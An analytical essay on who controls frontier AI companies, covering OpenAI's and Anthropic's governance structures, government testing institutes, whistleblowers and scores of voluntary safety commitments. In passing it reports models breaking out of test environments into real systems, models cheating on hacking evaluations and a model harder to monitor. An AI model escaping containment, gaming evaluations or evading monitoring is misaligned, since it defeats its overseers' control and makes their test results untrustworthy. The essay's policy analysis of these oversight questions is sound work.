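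Under the structure that took effect in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and could appoint and remove its directors. A foundation committee could halt a model's release. Delaware's attorney general also required directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security.

The directors can therefore still dismiss Altman. But when the structure took effect, Altman and nearly all the foundation's other directors sat on both boards, so they were mostly overseeing themselves. As far as the public knows, the foundation has never overruled management on a release. The clearest success in protecting OpenAI's internal check came when two state officials used their legal power over charities.

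### What Musk's lawsuit disclosed

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable mission he had funded. The lawsuit made private messages from 2017 public. OpenAI had no product to sell that year, but its founders were already negotiating over who would control a for-profit version of it. Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, warned Musk that the proposed terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. He argued that they had started OpenAI partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. In the same email, Sutskever asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI related to his political goals.

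Brockman was also thinking about money that year, and wondered in a private journal what would take him to $1 billion. Lawyers choose such passages to embarrass the other side, and OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had taken the journal out of context. Sutskever's email is harder to dismiss, because he wrote it to the people concerned, years before anyone sued. He knew both men well and worried about their wish for control at a time when there were no profits to divide.

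A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit against OpenAI in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). By then Musk had built a competitor, xAI, and stood to gain from anything that hurt OpenAI. The jurors did not have to decide whether a nonprofit board can restrain a chief executive, so the verdict does little to answer that question.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

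Anthropic's founders tried a different check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose most of its directors. Before listing on the stock market in November 2026, the company added a special share that gives the seven founders a majority of the votes on most other matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains the resulting five classes of stock.

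| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
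| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

*Anthropic IPO* (The News International, 2026) reports that Anthropic sought the founders' share to protect its safety mission. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (The Information) cites two people familiar with the plan, who said it would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Insulating them is a reasonable aim if it lets managers hold back a profitable model.

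The founders have also weakened their profit motive, but not their power motive. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. Doing so would not reduce their control, since Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of his shares and still have a say over the Class F vote. Founder control is not a sign of concern for safety either, since 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

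The board can overrule Amodei, and the trust chooses most of the board. But the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they disliked a release, they would have to rely on the directors they had chosen or replace them.

Even the trust's majority on the board has been fragile. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the trust was entitled to four of seven seats in early October, but one had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. As chief executive, Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote, so if the board had split evenly, he could have outvoted the directors who were there to oversee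 him. The trust could have prevented this by filling the empty seat.

The founders can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign before Altman could return, whereas Anthropic's staff have a class of shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described this class in September as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Employees may worry more about safety than their managers do, in which case their votes would strengthen the check, though many of them also own stock.

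The founders can also restrain one another. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, it votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. If they disagreed over whether safety justified a costly step that needed a shareholder vote, the decision could therefore pass to the investors whom the share was meant to keep out. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust has no end date, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic after enough founders have left.

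There is no publicly known case of the trust blocking a product or removing a director against Anthropic's commercial interest. In October 2026, its four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. If a dispute depended on whether a model had passed a difficult test, the trustees would need expert advice, and many of the relevant experts work for Anthropic. Outsiders also find it hard to judge how free the trustees are. In October, loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public.

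OpenAI and Anthropic have at least tried to give someone the power to overrule the people in charge. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin together do at Google's parent company. Renta writes in *Not Just a Few Companies, But a Few Individuals* that venture capitalists, Musk and Zuckerberg have pushed states into weakening corporate law, making it harder for pension funds and other shareholders to hold such insiders to account.

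### Better us than others

AI companies' general reply to the charge that they are seeking power is that, if powerful AI is coming whatever they do, careful people should be among those who build it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models calls the company's position "a calculated bet" of this kind. A careful company at the frontier can study the strongest models, show its rivals that a precaution is affordable, and speak to governments from experience.

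But any company can say this. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk offered xAI as an alternative to the existing labs. Each may have been right about its rivals, but each also added a competitor. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, an extra team can make all the others less careful.

A newcomer that is more careful than the others could still do more good than harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 20% if a careless company wins the race and 10% if a careful one does. If a careful company joins a race among careless ones and has a 40% chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 16%. But if its arrival speeds up the race enough to raise both risks by a quarter, the overall risk returns to 20%. The case for entering therefore depends on how much the newcomer speeds up the race. Its founders are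 badly placed to judge that, because an honest answer might be that they should close the company.

The same reasoning can justify every later model, since there will always be a less careful competitor. A company is more credible if it states in advance when it would stop competing. OpenAI did this in its 2018 charter, promising that if a safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. OpenAI has never announced that this condition was met.

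### Altman and Brockman on human control

Altman and Brockman set a broader condition in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" (AI more capable than people) than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They called on every frontier lab to make the same commitment.

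Under their proposal, labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The two men suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a measure, and they think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

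Those gaps matter because people can disagree in good faith about when humanity has lost control. Altman and Brockman differ on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). If nobody else has the authority to decide, each lab will decide for itself whether it has reached that point.

A limit on AI's abilities relative to people would also do little to restrain one company's power over other people. A system well below the limit that obeyed only its owner could still help that owner dominate everyone else. In August 2026, Altman warned against leaving AI in the hands of a few companies or people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). OpenAI also opposes such concentration in *Built for broad benefit*, but neither statement gives outsiders any power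 over the company.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had been more specific in May 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that they wanted the public to set the limits and goals of such systems democratically, and that they suggested an international agency with the power to inspect AI projects, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. In the 2026 proposal, Altman and Brockman still leave society to decide how far AI should surpass people, but they no longer say who would inspect AI projects.

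## What do the companies know that governments do not?

Inspectors of AI projects would depend on the companies for most of the evidence. Supporters of the knowledge argument think officials without this evidence will write rules that miss real dangers and obstruct harmless work. They conclude that the companies must have a large part in safety governance.

Much of what the companies know goes out of date quickly. Suppose a regulator had written a rule in August 2026 on how companies should monitor their models for bad behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes concerns that it was harder to monitor. OpenAI's researchers had worked with the model before its release, so they could have warned the regulator that the rule might soon stop working. An official who relied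 on published research would have found out only when the public did.

Some knowledge is hard to write down. An engineer who has managed large training runs may recognise early signs that one is going wrong, much as an experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before the instruments show it. A company can give a regulator its manuals, but reading them won't give the regulator the engineer's experience.

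In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab, DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He thought industry would probably have to provide most of its funding if it was to attract first-rate staff and pay for large-scale testing, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

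### What outsiders can rebuild, borrow or demand

The knowledge argument is weaker if outsiders can get the same knowledge in some other way, and that depends on the kind of knowledge.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. Someone who has them can run the model without the company's filters, retrain it and examine its inner workings, whereas a customer sees only its answers. Outsiders can't recreate a company's unreleased model, but they can study similar ones whose weights anyone can download. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. These are gaps between public releases, so outsiders are further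 behind the models that companies haven't released. To study those, they need the company's permission or a law that requires access. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Britain has no such law, and the US government relies on voluntary agreements.

Published research describes the general method for training a model but omits many details, which companies protect as trade secrets. Those details can change what a test result means. For example, if a company trained its model on questions like the ones in a safety test, a good score is weak evidence that the model is safe. Companies share some of this knowledge, and AISI says its collaborations give it "privileged access to their development approaches". A government could also compel a company to hand over its training records, but officials would still need to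 recognise which ones mattered.

Outsiders cannot reconstruct a company's records of incidents and internal use. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. The public learned of these incidents because the companies chose to announce them. Such records are probably the best candidates for compulsory disclosure, since they are easy to hand over and companies have an obvious motive to keep them quiet. California already requires developers to report serious incidents. In October 2026, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents too, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). But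 a company can report only the incidents it notices, and an official who cannot see the logs cannot tell whether a month without reports had no incidents or the company missed them.

Outsiders can build tests more easily than anything else on this list. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. In the United States, the data company Scale AI produced DualChem, a test to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale isn't a neutral supplier, since Meta bought about 49% of it in 2025.

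A government that runs the same tests as a company may get different results because it can afford less computing. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI also found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so somebody has to check how a model got its score.

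Finally, companies employ nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model, though governments can hire these people. In mid-2026 AISI's chief technology officer was a former head of OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that the institute has recruited well despite paying less than companies do. But what recruits know about their old employers soon goes out of date, so a government has to keep hiring.

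### Industry's share of AI research

Until the early 2000s, universities and companies did roughly equal amounts of AI research. A 2023 study in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies had moved far ahead. About 70% of people with doctorates in AI took jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Companies built 96% of the largest models, and their models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones, according to Eastwood's summary, *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. They also produced 91% of the leading benchmarks, the standard tests for measuring progress, which gave them a strong influence on what everyone else tried to improve.

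The gap has not closed since. Stanford University's AI Index found that nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 came from industry, up from 60% in 2023. Governments have bought computing power, but not on the same scale. AISI has priority access to British public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, while Anthropic has computing bills of about $70 billion due within a year. The British figure is the value of shared facilities and Anthropic's is a year of purchases, but that does not explain such a large difference.

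Thompson contrasts AI with drug research, which universities and companies share about equally. A university can find a promising drug target at reasonable cost and leave the expensive trials to a company. AI research is harder to divide, because adding an ability to a model like ChatGPT requires building on the whole model. Checking a model can also be expensive. Thompson points out that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build another model for comparison.

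These figures cover AI research in general. Safety research is harder to count, partly because companies don't publish everything they do. Some safety research also needs much less money, because a small team can test a model for dangerous abilities or look for weaknesses in a company's monitoring without training a large model of its own. The team mainly needs access to the company's models and monitoring systems.

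### What the government institutes can do

AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and dangerous biology or chemistry, whether their safeguards hold, whether they can do AI research or copy themselves without help, and how well they can influence people. It also tries to defeat the systems companies use to monitor their own models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. A government can evidently learn enough to find problems that the developer missed or had not fixed.

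However, AISI cannot compel a company to let it test anything. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. AISI regained access after 17 days.

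The companies' own government had asked them to withhold the models, so the profit motive does not explain this episode. The episode does show that voluntary access is worth little when a company has to choose between two governments. Britain could require access by law, but an American company would then have to decide which government to obey, and it might delay its British release instead.

The American counterpart to AISI is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $10 million on its operations in about 75 minutes. The center got a new director in April 2026, but he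 was gone within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute is now also its acting director.

CAISSI can still do serious work. In July 2026 it and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. But by August CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. In the autumn its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or soften findings to please the industry, while others hope that the connection will bring CAISSI more money and influence.

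OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That is some evidence against the view that AI companies want their overseers to stay ignorant, although OpenAI may also prefer federal testing to a collection of state laws.

The US government may know more than CAISI's budget suggests, because it has other ways to put pressure on companies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August it was secretly working out safety measures with the companies, which offered ideas that would keep their federal contracts coming, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). The White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but had not released it by September,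 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials may learn more about models this way, but the public cannot tell whether they are using what they know.

### Does knowing most mean deciding?

A company that knows its model well can estimate how likely the model is to cause harm. Deciding whether to release it also requires judging how much risk is acceptable, and knowledge of the model doesn't help much with that. Suppose a company's engineers correctly estimate that a new model would speed up the search for cancer drugs but add a one in a thousand chance each year of a deadly epidemic. They have no special insight into whether everyone else should accept that risk in exchange for the benefit. Similarly, a doctor usually knows far more than a patient about an experimental drug, but the patient decides whether to take it.

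Technical knowledge justifies some authority in an emergency. If an AI agent starts breaking into other people's computers, the engineer on duty has to be able to shut it down without asking an official. The company's conflict of interest matters less in that case, because shutting the agent down usually costs it money. But a decision to release a model can normally wait until someone else has looked at the evidence.

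Companies also lack some of the knowledge needed for safety decisions. A company cannot easily check whether its model's answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the correct answers are secret. This is why Anthropic has worked with the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies may also know which groups are trying to obtain a biological weapon, which a company generally will not. Companies can miss problems in their own systems too, and outside testers with deep access have found gaps that a company then worked to close.

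The companies' knowledge advantage is smallest for the systems that worry people most. A company may understand how to control these systems better than anyone else, but still not well enough to go ahead with building them. OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI. More than three years later, AISI said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

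Hassabis's argument about money doesn't justify industry control either. Testing at the scale he wants may well need more than governments now spend, but a government could collect the money as a fee and choose the testers itself. AISI's budget is tiny compared with any leading lab's revenue, so lack of money is a poor reason to let the labs supervise themselves.

### How dependence leads to capture

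A regulator that relies on companies for information can end up serving them without being bribed. The company chooses which tests to describe and what to call an incident, so officials start with the company's view of the problem. If access is voluntary, they also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. For example, if AISI found an embarrassing flaw in a model shortly before its release, it might hesitate to publish the finding for fear of losing access to the next model. There is no public evidence that AISI has withheld a finding for this reason.

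Officials and companies also draw on the same small group of experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to California's frontier AI law, says that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that governments should verify what companies tell them. One member of the guide's writing group has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. Another writer went to the California agency that receives companies' incident reports, so the state gains from these moves too. None of this shows that anyone's advice was biased, but people who may want a job at a lab have a reason not to antagonise it.

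Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the leading labs writing them. Cohere competes with those labs, so he has an interest here too. But he is right that the firms with the most knowledge could write a standard that they already meet and that their smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

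Officials can depend less on companies by asking for evidence that someone else can check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on such evidence rather than on faith in institutions. For example, a company might tell a regulator that its monitoring catches 99% of an agent's attempts to break the rules. The regulator would learn more by staging its own attempts and counting how many the system caught. It would still need access and some engineering help from the company, but not the company's opinion on whether the system was good enough.

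### Employees as a source

Employees can tell outsiders what a company has not disclosed, and companies have sometimes made this costly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth most of what they owned. After the news site Vox reported these terms in May 2024, OpenAI removed them and released most former employees from them. It said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares.

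The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish anyone who went public after other routes had failed. California's frontier AI law now protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if their employer has broken no other law.

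Researchers have continued to resign in public. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several left OpenAI and Anthropic in a single week in February 2026. In September, Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic reached more than 100 million people overnight. Days later, Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, warned that AI might "kill us all".

People who resign in protest are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so outsiders who hear only from them may get a distorted picture. Coxon's case is stronger than most. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon, and they had more to lose by speaking than someone who had already left.

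Coxon and Chughtai, however, mainly gave the public their judgement of where AI was heading. A regulator can do little with a general warning, however well informed. It needs specific facts, such as a failed test, a safeguard that nobody switched on or a report that a manager ignored. OpenAI staff reportedly gave their own company a specific warning about cybersecurity months before the hack of Hugging Face. A regulator that had received it could have asked OpenAI for the relevant records while there was still time to act.

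## Have companies kept their safety promises?

AI companies made most of their safety promises in public, so outsiders can compare the promises with what the companies have published since. Several groups have done this and broadly agree on which companies do best. But none of them could see what the companies did internally, so they often could not tell a broken promise from one that a company had kept without saying so.

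### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- red-team their models, meaning that staff and outside experts attack a model to find its dangers
- share information about risks with governments and one another
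- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- mark the audio and images that their models generate
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- study AI's risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people understand it and benefit from it

The July version covered only models more powerful than the leading ones of the time, such as GPT-4. The White House created no way to check whether companies did any of this.

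In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied each one to all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

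One indicator comes from a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. To pass, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had enough resources or the authority to act. Google and Inflection passed because their documents described safety assessments before a model's launch and teams with a full range of tools to block malicious users. OpenAI failed because the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team, although it had announced a Safety and Security Committee. A company could therefore fail because its team had a different name.

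The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta both scored 67%, and no other company scored above 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. (The study's tables put the average at 23% because they give full marks to Palantir, which does not develop frontier models.) A company could guard its weights and still score zero if it published too little about how it did so. Only the promise about public reports required companies to tell the public anything, and describing their security in detail could help thieves. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to guard weights that are expensive to produce. The low scores are therefore better evidence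 of secrecy than of neglect. Some of the secrecy was probably unnecessary, since for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company published enough to pass.

The method can also produce scores that are too high. Meta passed on protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, but Wang and colleagues point out that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Anthropic got a full score for marking AI-generated audio and images because its models produced neither. Scores like Anthropic's helped make marking the best-kept promise, with an average of 92%. The average was 84% among the eight companies whose models did produce audio or images.

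Companies' own accounts of whether they kept their promises are no substitute for outside scoring. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted that as public reporting and looked for information beyond it. Salesforce cited a programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but didn't say that it covered the company's AI systems.

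The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself earned points on only two indicators, both about sharing information, which explains at most 7 percentage points of the gap. The Forum may be responsible for some of the rest, since it publishes technical guidance that helps members keep such promises. But its members are also six of the seven companies that signed first, so it is almost impossible to separate the effect of joining the Forum from whatever made these companies sign early.

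The companies that signed early may have done so because they already did much of what they were promising. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before it promised such testing. Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so the scores cannot show how much the promises changed what the companies did.

Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* reached a similar conclusion when she contacted the first seven signatories a year after they signed. Six replied, and she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and on letting outsiders report flaws.

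### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers much that companies never promised. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Five of the companies also answered a survey.

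A panel of six academics and one campaigner then graded the companies, with each reviewer covering the domains they knew best. They followed written standards for each grade. In governance, for instance, an A required clear and enforceable accountability at every level of the company, while a C required only basic mechanisms that the company might apply inconsistently. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked. The Institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

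| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Existential safety, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Existential safety here means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers looked at each company's strategy, its monitoring of the models it uses internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. The best grade has risen slightly since the previous edition, when, according to The Independent, no company got above a D. But the reviewers found that the three leaders had no explicit strategy, and that they scored above the rest only because they had done more research and helped more outside researchers.

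Some of the changes in overall grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so slightly more generous scoring would have left its grade unchanged. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek were larger, but a company's grade can fall because it disclosed less or because the Institute asked about something new, as well as because it behaved worse. Reviewers criticised xAI for large gaps in its testing and cited reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children. xAI also declined to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition, and the Institute had added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use.

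The reviewers grade companies against their own view of what safety requires, so a company could keep every promise it has made and still get a poor grade. The existential-safety grades therefore show that seven informed people find the companies' plans unconvincing.

In places, the reviewers came close to judging whether companies had kept their promises. Companies had agreed in 2023 to let outside experts test their models, but the reviewers found that this testing was seldom fully independent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay some of their testers. OpenAI also indicated that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. The reviewers reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took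 this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it.

The Institute is not a neutral examiner. It says it publishes the grades to create "reputational pressure", and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Institute's press release for the previous edition, quotes the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, complaining that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants". One of the ten indicators for information sharing records whether a company endorsed the Institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the strictest reviewers pulled the averages down.

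The ranking deserves more trust than the grades, because this kind of bias would probably lower every company's grade more than it would change their order. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took the top three places in the White House scores, where different researchers asked different questions about an earlier period.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

Checking whether a company has published a safety framework is easier than judging whether its plans are good enough. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Each framework was to define the level at which a risk became intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields.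 Four more companies signed later.

The best available count comes from METR, which proposed such frameworks in 2023 and offers to help companies write them. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories, including ten of the original 16. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices but not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The remaining six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

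METR had listed the same 12 companies in March 2025, just after the deadline, although xAI's framework was still a draft. No other signatory published one during the rest of the year, and Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in June 2026. The summit seems to have given companies a reason to publish, but those that missed the deadline suffered no penalty and had little reason to publish once the summit had passed.

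Publishing a framework fulfils only part of the promise. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the 12 frameworks in place in December 2025 set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight gave conditions for halting its development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So fewer than a third of the signatories had put in writing the main things that all of them had promised. Four of those six are the companies that, according to the Index's reviewers, had weakened their pause commitments by the following summer. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reports that the Midas Project, an advocacy group, found soon after the deadline that most of the original signatories had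 failed to fulfil some part of the promise.

A framework can contain every element and still commit a company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave 0% for a practice the framework did not mention, 25% for partial treatment and 100% for exemplary treatment. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

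These numbers look worse than they are, because the aviation and nuclear industries have had decades to develop their practices. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing treatment of each criterion from the other frameworks. Companies could therefore improve their frameworks a great deal without developing new measures.

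Many frameworks are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has followed them. If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards when a model poses a "severe" risk, the company could release almost any model and maintain that it had kept its word. Stelling and colleagues found language like this throughout the frameworks. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most said only that they "may consider" significant steps such as a pause.

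A company can also change its safety framework. xAI included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but left them out of the final version of August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds. xAI may have had a good reason for the change, but Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in companies' frameworks appeared to have weakened over time without a clear justification.

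These scores have weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped G42 write its framework, which came third. SaferAI also supplied criteria and evidence for the safety-frameworks part of the Future of Life Institute's Index, so the two assessments of frameworks are not independent. Stelling and colleagues also judged only the text of the frameworks. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its framework contains firmer commitments, but the Index, which also counts research and testing, puts Google DeepMind well ahead. xAI got credit for promising in its framework to share test results, even though it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report those results.

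### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team's work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Few companies have attached a number to a safety promise, and this one was expensive because OpenAI could have used the same chips to train or run products.

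The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20%.

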